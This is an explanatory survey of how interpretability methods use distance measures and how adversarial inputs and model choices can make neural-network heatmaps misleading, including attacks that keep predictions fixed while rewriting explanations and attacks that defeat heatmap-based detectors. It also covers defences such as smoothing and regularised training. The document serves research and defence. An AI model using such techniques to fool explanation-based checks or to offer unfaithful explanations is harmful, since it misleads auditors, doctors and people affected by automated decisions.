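# Distance measures in interpretability, and adversarial inputs that make explanations misleading

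## What explanations of neural networks claim, and where distances enter

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are adjusted during training until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone with access to the network can run it, but reading its parameters reveals almost nothing about why it classified one photograph as "malignant" or one loan application as "refuse". Interpretability, which many authors also call explainability, is the field that tries to answer such questions.

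Interpretability methods produce explanations, which are accounts of why a model produced an output. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered, and these scores form a heatmap when drawn over an image. Other methods point to a similar example in the training data, list the features that were active inside the network, or pick out a circuit, a small set of the model's components that supposedly does the task. Language models can also write out their reasoning as text. Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model is built. Many are local, meaning that they cover a single output instead of the whole model.

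An explanation of a neural network is a claim about what happens inside it, and usually nobody can check that claim by looking. Researchers can, however, compute how close two things are. They might find that two heatmaps are 90% alike, or that a simplified model gives the same answers as the real one, and use that number as evidence for the claim. This article calls any such number a distance measure, including similarity scores, which rise as two things get closer. A good score doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, and an attacker can exploit this with an adversarial input. Such an input is usually close to an ordinary one, and somebody has searched for it because it makes a model or its explanation go wrong.

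### Faithful and plausible

A landlord rejects a prospective tenant because of her surname, but tells her that another applicant had a higher income. She believes him because landlords do care about income. The other applicant may well have earned more, but the landlord never compared their incomes. His explanation is plausible because it convinces her, but unfaithful because it doesn't describe how he decided. If he had drawn a name from a hat and told her so, his explanation would have been faithful, but she might not have believed it.

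Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same distinction for machines, between explanations that are plausible and explanations that are faithful to the model's reasoning, and warn against conflating the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there because it has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

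Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

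*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, repeats the warning that faithfulness and plausibility need not go together. It adds that people tend to trust a prediction more readily when it comes with any explanation, often without examining the explanation. Someone who does examine a heatmap and finds it strange still cannot tell whether the model or the heatmap is wrong.

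Since human judgement can't be used to test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers rely on assumptions about similarity. Jacovi and Goldberg found that two of these underlie much of the published work. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for similar inputs that lead to similar decisions. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Nobody can answer whether an explanation shows what the model did, so both assumptions replace that question with whether two things are close, which a computer can calculate.

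The swap works much better for refuting than for proving, because one bad pair is enough to refute a method, whereas a proof might have to cover the entire input space. The assumptions are also open to doubt. In *What Makes a Good Explanation*, a survey of the formulas researchers use to describe explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that if the model's output changes quickly from input to input, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too. Jacovi and Goldberg also think searching for counterexamples has become unproductive, because an explanation must lose information to simplify, and will therefore always depart from the model on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

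### Three jobs for a distance

The experimenter first limits how far an input may change. If *x* is the original input, written as a list of numbers, and *x′* is the altered one, then *x′* must lie within some radius of *x*. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, mention three common ways to measure the change: ℓ₀ counts the values that differ, ℓ₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

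The choice of distance can change which of two altered images counts as closer to the original. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Changing every value by 8 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 8, an ℓ₂ distance of about 3,104 and an ℓ₀ distance of 150,528. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives distances of 255, 255 and 1, respectively. The image with changes everywhere is therefore closer to the original under ℓ∞ but farther under ℓ₂ and ℓ₀. Ghorbani and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because it tightly limits the change to each value.

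In work on images, the radius is a proxy for whether a person would notice a difference. But Subhash and colleagues describe cases where an altered input looks the same to a human and produces a very different representation, the vector of activations that the network computes internally. Some researchers therefore measure closeness between representations rather than between inputs.

Another use of distances is to compare two explanations or two representations. The distance should reflect whether two heatmaps highlight the same region, or whether two lists of important words agree. Candidates include rank correlation, cosine similarity and top-k overlap (the share of the k highest-scoring items that two explanations have in common). These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair.

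A distance can also compare a simplified stand-in with the real model. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that someone fits to imitate the real one and reads in its place. If *f* is the model and *g* the surrogate, Subhash and colleagues write the comparison as a sum of losses,

$$\sum_{x} L\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big),$$

where *L* is some penalty for each disagreement and the sum runs over a chosen set of inputs. A low total shows that *g* gives nearly the same outputs as *f* on those inputs. To conclude that *g* also works the way *f* does, one needs the model assumption.

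### What makes a distance a metric

A distance *d* is a metric if it meets four conditions: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, the distance between two different things is greater than zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The last condition is called the triangle inequality, *d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)*. The ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances meet all four conditions, but several scores that interpretability research relies on heavily do not.

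Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so identical vectors score 1, whereas a distance between them should be 0. Subtracting the score from 1 fixes this, but the result is still not a metric. A heatmap and a copy with every value doubled have distance zero, because the angle ignores length. The triangle inequality also fails. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, which is more than the sum of the two distances between neighbors, 0.29 each.

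Top-k overlap has a milder defect. One minus the overlap is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it is zero for any two explanations with the same top k items, even if those items are in a different order or the remaining items differ.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when the two are equal. However, it depends on direction. The divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51 (using natural logarithms), while the divergence in the other direction is 0.37. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality. The divergence from the fair coin to a 75% coin plus the divergence from the 75% coin to the 90% coin is only 0.24, less than half the direct divergence of 0.51.

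A score that is not a metric can still be useful, and a search can still use it. But without the triangle inequality, a series of small changes puts no simple limit on the difference between the first and last explanations. And if the score between two different explanations is zero, someone can replace one with the other while the score stays at zero.

### The search for a misleading input

Write *E(x)* for the explanation of the model's output on *x*, *D* for a distance between explanations and ε for the allowed radius. The general problem is then

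$$\max_{x'} \; D\big(E(x),\,E(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x')=f(x).$$

The problem is to find the input whose explanation differs most from that of *x*, among all inputs within ε of *x* for which the model gives the same output. Ghorbani and colleagues posed the problem in this form for image classifiers. By "same output" they meant the same predicted label, so the model's confidence in that label can change.

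The formula uses two distances, one to limit how far the input can change and one to measure how much the explanations differ, and the answer depends on both. A successful search produces two close inputs with the same label and different explanations. Under the prediction assumption, this counts against the explanation method, but it does not show which explanation was wrong or whether the model relied on different things in the two cases.

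The worst case also doesn't show how common bad cases are. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compute both the worst case and the share of inputs inside the radius that would mislead. They search for the worst *x′* with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate images and needs only the outputs of the model and of the explanation method. They describe misleading inputs as normally rare, so random noise is less likely to produce one, but an attacker can still search for them.

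### Three ways to be misled

An explanation can change while the model's output stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a heatmap of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. The heatmap for a second image, which looks identical and which the model also labels malignant, highlights a completely different area. Attacks on heatmaps are the classic example, but the harm is not limited to images. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes a loan applicant whom the model correctly rejects but who is given the wrong reason, so she fixes something that did not cause the rejection.

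The reverse also happens: the output changes and the explanation does not. The model now calls the image something false, and the heatmap looks just as it did when the label was correct, so a reader who uses the heatmap as a check finds nothing amiss. Huang and colleagues treat this and the previous case as the two types of misinterpretation, and they write this one as a search in the opposite direction,

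$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(E(x),\,E(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

They need a cut-off for "the same explanation". For one of their measures, correlation between heatmaps, they use a rule of thumb that counts maps as consistent above 0.6, inconsistent below 0.4, and inconclusive in between.

In this second test, a small distance between explanations is a failure, whereas in the first it was the desired result. A method that produced the same heatmap for every input would be perfectly stable but would fail the second test every time, so stability alone is a poor goal. Huang and colleagues report that none of the explanation methods they compared was the most robust against both kinds of attack.

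In the remaining case, the output and the explanation both look coherent, but the stated cause is not the real one. Vadillo and colleagues describe two versions. A model may misclassify an input while the explanation fits the wrong class, which makes the mistake more convincing, or it may predict reoffending from factors that are unethical to use while the explanation lists only acceptable ones. They argue that a reader with no expertise may accept almost any explanation, while an expert will catch a plain error and can be misled only by ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph of two objects where the model labels the minor one and the heatmap highlights it.

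Comparing explanations of neighbouring inputs may not reveal that they are false, because they can all be false in the same way. A surrogate can also closely match a model's outputs while relying on a different feature. Suppose a bank's model decides by postcode, and postcode and income are closely correlated in the data. A surrogate that uses only income will reproduce most of the decisions, so its distance from the model will be small. To find out which feature the model uses, someone would have to change the postcode while holding income fixed and see whether the model's output changes.

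### Cooperative and adversarial settings

How worrying this is depends on who supplies the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish two settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when a developer debugs her own model, or when a company builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it and wants the explanations to be as helpful as possible. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank refuses a loan and provides the explanation to an applicant who wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank knows that she may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to pick one she cannot contest.

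The adversary here is the explainer, who does not need to tamper with any input. Bordt and colleagues note that the explainer can choose the explanation algorithm, its settings, the model itself, and often the reference dataset, which is the group of people with whom some methods compare the applicant. On a standard set of German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations (statements of the form "you would have got the loan if…") for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, two quite different models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their attributions could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. An auditor reading the code might catch a deliberate attack on an explanation method, but would find it much harder to argue that a bank should have picked the other, equally accurate model. These demonstrations on small datasets show that explainers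 have this freedom, but not that any bank has used it.

Bordt and colleagues also hold that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision. This conflicts only partly with the idea of a faithful explanation, which is supposed to describe the model's actual reasoning. There may be many accurate ways to summarise a computation, but an explanation such as "your income was too low" is still false if the model never uses income. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out explanation methods whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they doubt that anything can rank the plausible methods that remain.

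They argue that an outside examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model. Once she can do that, they advise her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by measuring whether the model treats different groups alike on data she has chosen. They leave open how much such queries can reveal, and they have in mind models that make decisions about people from tables of personal data, with a separate explanation for each decision. A single applicant has only one refusal and one explanation to go on, unless other applicants share theirs.

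## Image heatmaps that change while the prediction stays the same

### How a gradient heatmap is computed

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The simplest heatmap shows how strongly that score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Each of these responses is a partial derivative, and together they make up the gradient. Computing the gradient takes little computation because it needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the same procedure developers use during training to work out how each parameter affects the error, and continues it back to the pixels.

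Write *S(x)* for the winning score on image *x*. Ghorbani and colleagues define the importance of the *j*-th value in the image as

$$I_j(x)=\frac{\left|\partial S/\partial x_j\right|}{\sum_i \left|\partial S/\partial x_i\right|}.$$

Because of the absolute values, a pixel counts as important whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. The division makes the importances add up to 1, so only their relative sizes matter.

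A gradient measures how the network's score responds to very small changes in the pixels. When the score is already near its maximum, extra evidence barely raises it, so even the pixels that produced the high score can have gradients close to zero. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images. Other methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use their own rules to pass relevance scores backwards through the network.

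### The attacks of 2017 and 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked SqueezeNet, a small classifier, on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They ran three searches of 300 steps each: one reduced the importance of the pixels that had mattered most, another moved the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and the last drew importance towards a chosen region. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence hardly changed. On a photograph of a trailer truck, one search moved the heatmap's focus to a cloud above the truck.

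When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from every value in an image, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps mostly intact, so the overlap score overstates how different they would look to a person. The searches reduced both overlap and rank correlation much more than noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

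These searches mostly pushed a heatmap away from where it had been. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, instead made it match a complete target. If *h* is the heatmap, *hᵗ* the target and *g* the network's output, they looked for an altered image *x′* that minimises

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2 .$$

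The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. The experiments covered six heatmap methods on VGG-16, a larger ImageNet classifier, with 100 photographs per method. The target for each photograph was the heatmap of another photograph picked at random, so a picture of a dog could end up with the heatmap of a cat. In one demonstration, the target was a written sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated.

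The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. Every photograph kept its class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. The formula does not limit how much the photograph can change. Dombrowski and colleagues measured that change afterwards with similarity scores and checked the images by eye, so they give no single perturbation size to compare with the earlier attack's 8 out of 255.

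Both groups had to get round the same obstacle. To search for a better *x′*, an attacker needs to know how the heatmap changes with the pixels, and since the heatmap is itself a derivative, this means taking second derivatives. Most image networks use an activation function called the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero and the search has nothing to follow. Both groups therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with a smooth replacement, the softplus,

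$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

and then tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network. The larger β is, the closer the softplus comes to the ReLU.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

The images that have the same winning score as the original photograph form a surface in the space of images, much as the points at one height on a hillside form a contour line. The steepest way up the hill is at right angles to the contour line. Likewise, the gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so it is perpendicular to the surface. If *u* is a direction along the surface, the score *S* does not change in that direction, so ∇*S* · *u* = 0.

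An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to stay on the surface of inputs that produce that output, and the change in the heatmap depends on how much this surface bends. The gradient turns slowly where the surface curves gently, but a small step around a sharp bend can nearly reverse it. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the prediction is piecewise linear while the heatmap is piecewise constant, so a small step across a kink can make the heatmap jump even though the prediction hardly changes.

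A function of two inputs is enough to show the effect:

$$f(x,y)=x+0.1\sin(100y),\qquad \nabla f=\big(1,\;10\cos(100y)\big).$$

At *y* = 0, the gradient is (1, 10). At *y* = π/100 ≈ 0.0314, the sine is zero again, so the output is the same for the same *x*, but the gradient is (1, −10). A heatmap that keeps the signs would show that raising *y* increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second. A heatmap of absolute values would be identical at both points, assigning 10/11, or 91%, of the importance to *y*. But halfway between them, at *y* = 0.0157, the gradient is (1, 0), so the heatmap would assign all the importance to *x*. The output there is 0.1 higher, and lowering *x* by 0.1 restores the original output.

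Dombrowski and colleagues turned the geometric picture into a bound. Let *n* be the gradient scaled to length 1, which keeps the relative importance of the pixels. For two points *p* and *q* on the same surface of equal output,

$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,q)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,q).$$

Here λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface near *p*, and *d* is the length of the shortest path from *p* to *q* along the surface. The second inequality holds for softplus networks, with a constant *C* that depends on the network's weights. The proof also requires that the gradient never shrinks to zero in the neighbourhood. Since a ReLU corresponds to an infinitely large β, the bound sets no limit for a ReLU network.

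Path length matters because two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. In the example, the straight-line distance from *y* = 0 to *y* = 0.0314 is 0.0314, but the curve of equal output bends out and back over a length of about 0.204. Its curvature peaks at 1,000 halfway along. Multiplying this curvature by the path length gives a bound of about 204 on the change in the scaled gradient. This bound is useless as an estimate here, since the actual change is 1.99 and two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. It does show that reducing the curvature or the path length would limit how much the heatmap can change. With sin(*y*) in place of sin(100*y*), the curvature never exceeds 0.1, and the same step in *y* could change the scaled gradient by no more than about 0.003.

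Ghorbani and colleagues gave a different argument, based on the number of pixels. To a first approximation, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by *H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has *H* = 0, so nobody can manipulate its heatmap. The simplest model they considered vulnerable is a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function, *S* = *g*(*w* · *x*). Changing every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε times the total of the absolute weights. For an image with 150,528 values and equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that total is about 388, so changing each value by 0.01 raises the sum by about 3.9.

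The arithmetic shows why large images are vulnerable, but this model's normalised heatmap does not change, because its gradient is always a multiple of *w* and every importance grows or shrinks by the same factor. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a function of the same form as an example of a stable explanation. A heatmap can only be rearranged if the gradient changes direction, and that requires more than one weighted sum. Larger networks also give an attacker more freedom. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most changes the heatmap with the direction that most changes the prediction on 1,000 small images, and concluded that the two can be at right angles.

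### Whether the gradient misleads

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of heatmaps to the network rather than to the heatmap method. A gradient heatmap measures the network's sensitivity to extremely small changes at one image, and it measures this correctly both before and after the attack. The heatmap changes because the network's sensitivity really is different at the two images.

The two-input example partly supports them. At *y* = 0, raising *y* by 0.001 raises the output by 0.01, just as the gradient predicts. But a reader who sees 91% of the importance assigned to *y* will conclude that the output depends mainly on *y*, which is false over larger changes. The *y* term always stays between −0.1 and 0.1, while moving *x* from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1.

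Whether a heatmap should measure the local slope or the effect of a larger change depends on how much the inputs vary in practice. If *y* only varies by a thousandth, its slope of 10 matters and the heatmap is informative. If *y* varies by whole units, the slope at any one point is nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients measures the effect of the larger change. With (0, 0) as the reference, it assigns 1 to *x* and 0 to *y* at both (1, 0) and (1, 0.0314), so the reversal disappears. However, its result depends on the reference, and Dombrowski and colleagues could still manipulate it on real networks.

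Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) includes a theorem that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any choice of slopes perpendicular to the surface. Two models can therefore agree on every realistic image and have very different gradients, because part of each gradient describes the effect of changes that no realistic image would show. A doctor reading the heatmap cannot tell which part that is, so the gradient is usually the wrong measure for her purposes, even when it is calculated exactly.

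### Smoothing the activation function

Because β is a factor in the bound, lowering it could make heatmaps harder to manipulate. The second derivative of the softplus is at most β/4, so the function curves less sharply when β is small. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions and compute the heatmap on a copy that uses a softplus with β of about 1. When they lowered β for manipulated images, the heatmap from before the attack reappeared.

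An older technique, SmoothGrad, works similarly. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their heatmaps. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that softplus smoothing gives the same result as averaging over infinitely many noisy copies. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods produce similar-looking heatmaps. SmoothGrad typically needs between 10 and 50 copies, while softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass.

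An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap directly. When tested, such attacks did not get as close to their target heatmaps, even though they changed the images by a similar amount or more. This is good evidence that smoothing makes an attack harder, but the attacker could still make progress toward the target.

The repair makes the heatmaps less faithful, because the smoothed copy is a different function from the network that made the prediction. For small β, the copy's gradient heatmaps start to resemble those of other methods, such as LRP. In the two-input example, averaging over noise in *y* with a standard deviation of 0.05 makes the gradient practically (1, 0) everywhere. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the gradient at *y* = 0 is still (1, 9.95). Whoever sets the amount of smoothing is choosing the size of change that the heatmap describes, and needs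 a reason for that choice.

Dombrowski and colleagues raised the softplus parameter β from 10 to 100 in most of their attacks, to stay close to the ReLU, but used 0.8 when they tested smoothing as a defence. Tang and colleagues overlook this difference when they argue that smoothing is not enough, on the grounds that earlier attacks had already replaced the ReLU with a softplus and still succeeded.

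Tang and colleagues propose changing the network itself instead. They fine-tune it so that its prediction stays the same when an image moves perpendicular to the gradient, which flattens the surface of equal output around the training images. Their procedure avoids second derivatives, which would add a lot of computation to training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, they let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The heatmaps before and after the attack had a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for a network that only used a softplus. The advantage was smaller on handwritten digits, where the softplus network did slightly better on top-k overlap in one test. Both datasets are far simpler than photographs, and the networks had only four layers.

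### Wrong predictions with normal heatmaps

Some researchers had hoped to use heatmaps to detect adversarial inputs, because an input altered to make a network misclassify a picture often produces a strange heatmap too. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack designed to defeat this check. The attack searches for small changes to each pixel that make the network predict a wrong class chosen by the attacker while keeping the heatmap close to that of the unaltered image. The attacker needs full access to the classifier and the heatmap method.

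They tested two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, on 1,000 correctly classified photographs each, with four heatmap methods:

- GRAD, the plain gradient
- CAM, which combines the activations of the last convolutional layer
- MASK, which looks for a small region whose replacement by noise lowers the score
- RTS, a second network that has learned to predict heatmaps directly

The attack produced the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. An ordinary attack that ignored the heatmap succeeded every time, so also targeting the heatmap lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

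These success rates measure only how often the attack produced a wrong prediction. To compare heatmaps, Zhang and colleagues divided the area highlighted for both the altered and unaltered images by the total area highlighted for either. This overlap averaged above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. They treat 0.5 as the threshold for a plausible heatmap, following a convention in object detection. The plain gradient had the lowest overlap, perhaps because the attack uses gradients to change the prediction and disturbs them in the process. On a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions, the overlap was above 0.62 for all four methods.

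Zhang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that each heatmap method captures only one aspect of what the network does, so an attacker can keep that aspect fixed while changing the rest. To test this, they built images meant to produce both a wrong class and a heatmap highlighting a random patch, and again succeeded in at least 99% of cases. They also found that images built to fool one method rarely fooled another. Images built to fool RTS changed the RTS heatmap by an average of 0.01 per pixel but the CAM heatmap by 0.17, not much less than the 0.22 from an ordinary attack.

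Because of this low transfer, Zhang and colleagues first proposed showing several kinds of heatmap side by side. They did not build this defence, and they note that different methods disagree even on unaltered images and that an attacker could include all of them in the search. A similar problem weakened another defence, a detector that smooths an image and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught about 99% of the attacks on MASK and RTS, but only 17% and 3% respectively when Zhang and colleagues added the detector to the search.

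Their second defence trains the heatmap method on attacked images. They rewarded RTS for producing different heatmaps for an image and its attacked version. After this training, attacked images had visibly abnormal heatmaps, while the heatmaps of ordinary images hardly changed. They tested this only on RTS, a network with its own parameters. A plain gradient method has no parameters to train except the classifier's. The training also makes heatmaps more sensitive to small changes in the image, which is the opposite of what smoothing does.

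### Whether robust predictions bring robust heatmaps

Developers often defend predictions through adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Several groups noticed that the resulting networks have heatmaps with fewer highlighted pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, the score can change, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Adversarial training therefore implicitly penalises that sum, which tends to push many of the gradient's entries to zero. However, a heatmap with few highlighted pixels can still be easy to manipulate.

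Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the link directly in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* Like Dombrowski and colleagues, they altered images to push their heatmaps towards a target, and they counted a network as more robust if its heatmap ended up farther from the target. They also added a term to adversarial training that either discouraged the heatmap from changing under random noise ("flattening") or encouraged it to change ("sharpening"). The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much of the initial distance the attack removed.

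| Network and training | Accuracy under attack | Distance to target before (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, ordinary | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| ConvNet, adversarial | 35% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| ConvNet, adversarial with flattening | 35% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| ConvNet, adversarial with sharpening | 35% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 56% |
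| ResNet-18, adversarial | 29% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial with flattening | 30% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial with sharpening | 29% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

Flattening and sharpening changed the final distance greatly but barely changed accuracy under attack, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly linked. Flattening made heatmaps less robust by their measure, although they describe it as an improvement in their conclusion.

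Much of this arises because heatmaps with few highlighted pixels are farther from their targets to begin with, as Chen and colleagues observe. Suppose two heatmaps each spread a total importance of 1 evenly over *k* pixels and have no pixels in common. The squared distance between them is 2/*k*, which is 0.2 for 10 pixels and 0.002 for 1,000. A network can thus look more robust simply because its heatmaps are sparser. Comparing the share of the distance removed is fairer, and by that measure adversarial training helped ResNet-18 but hurt the smaller ConvNet. Training for robust predictions may stabilise heatmaps, but this needs to be tested for each network.

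### Attacks and defences of 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks need less access to the network. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues had to compute derivatives inside it. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, use only its predictions and heatmaps, and alter the image in a single step. They report very different heatmaps with the same predicted class on ResNet-18 and on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted manipulation to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and assumes the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system.

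An attacker who controls the model can change the heatmaps without altering the images. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to produce misleading class activation maps (CAMs) that highlight the edges of the image. These maps are usually computed from the score of a single class, but a prediction depends on how the scores compare. Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity varies with the image, it changes the gradient of each score. The paper proposes computing the map from the whole decision instead of a single class score.

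*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proposes a defense that makes networks smoother as a by-product of how they are trained, with no new architecture and little extra computation. It argues that replacing the activation function can make a network perform worse, and that explicit penalties on curvature do not scale easily. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data, so the benefits may not extend beyond images.

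*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection to defences that only stabilise heatmaps. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them could have a stable heatmap and still be using the wrong feature. The proposed training therefore also penalises a network when its heatmap doesn't match the features it should use. This may improve the network, but it also trains the network to produce heatmaps that people approve of, so a good-looking heatmap afterwards is weaker evidence that the network relies on those features.

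## How to measure whether two explanations differ

Whether an attack on a heatmap has succeeded depends on the score used to compare the heatmaps before and after the attack. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise greatly reduced top-k overlap, but another score might have led to a different conclusion. Researchers have not agreed on which score to use. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics for evaluating explanations into 41 groups.

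### Four scores on a strip of six pixels

Top-k overlap only counts how many of the *k* highest-scoring pixels two heatmaps share. Rank correlation compares how the heatmaps order all the pixels by importance, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite one. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, while Kendall's compares the number of pixel pairs that the heatmaps order the same way with the number they order oppositely.

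Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows and averages the results. Euclidean distance is the ℓ₂ distance, here measured between heatmaps.

Two pairs of six-pixel heatmaps show what these scores leave out. In the shifted pair, (0, 9, 0, 8, 0, 7) and (9, 0, 8, 0, 7, 0), every peak has moved one pixel to the left. In the reversed pair, (9, 8, 7, 0, 0, 0) and (7, 8, 9, 0, 0, 0), the same three pixels matter, but their order of importance is reversed. The SSIM values use a single window covering the whole strip.

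| Score | Shifted pair | Reversed pair | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0 | 1 | Order within the top three, all other pixels, how far a peak moved |
| Spearman correlation | −0.87 | 0.74 | Size of the attributions, how far a peak moved |
| Kendall correlation | −0.75 | 0.50 | Size of the attributions, how far a peak moved |
| SSIM | −0.98 | 0.96 | Which window a difference is in, how far a peak moved |
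| Euclidean distance | 19.7 | 2.8 | How far a peak moved |

Nobody would notice a one-pixel shift on a full-size heatmap, yet all five numbers for the shifted pair are close to the worst possible. The Euclidean distance would still be 19.7 if the peaks had moved to the far side of a large image, because it depends only on whether the peaks coincide, not on how far apart they are.

For the reversed pair, the top-3 overlap is perfect. Spearman's correlation is also fairly high, but only because the three zeros have not moved. Among the other three pixels, it is −1. Background pixels count as much as any others in a rank correlation, and most photographs have a great many of them.

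Euclidean distance also grows when a heatmap merely gets brighter overall. *FRInGe* (2026) avoids this by scaling the heatmaps to length 1 before comparing them.

The choice of score can also change whether one network looks more stable than another. *SAM* (2020) varied the number of samples used by LIME, a method that scores whole patches of an image, and compared the resulting heatmaps. Under SSIM, networks trained to resist attacks had more consistent heatmaps than ordinary networks. Under a score that compares the directions of edges, the two kinds of network were about equally sensitive. The paper suggests that the edge score is too high for LIME in general, because the borders of the patches appear in every heatmap.

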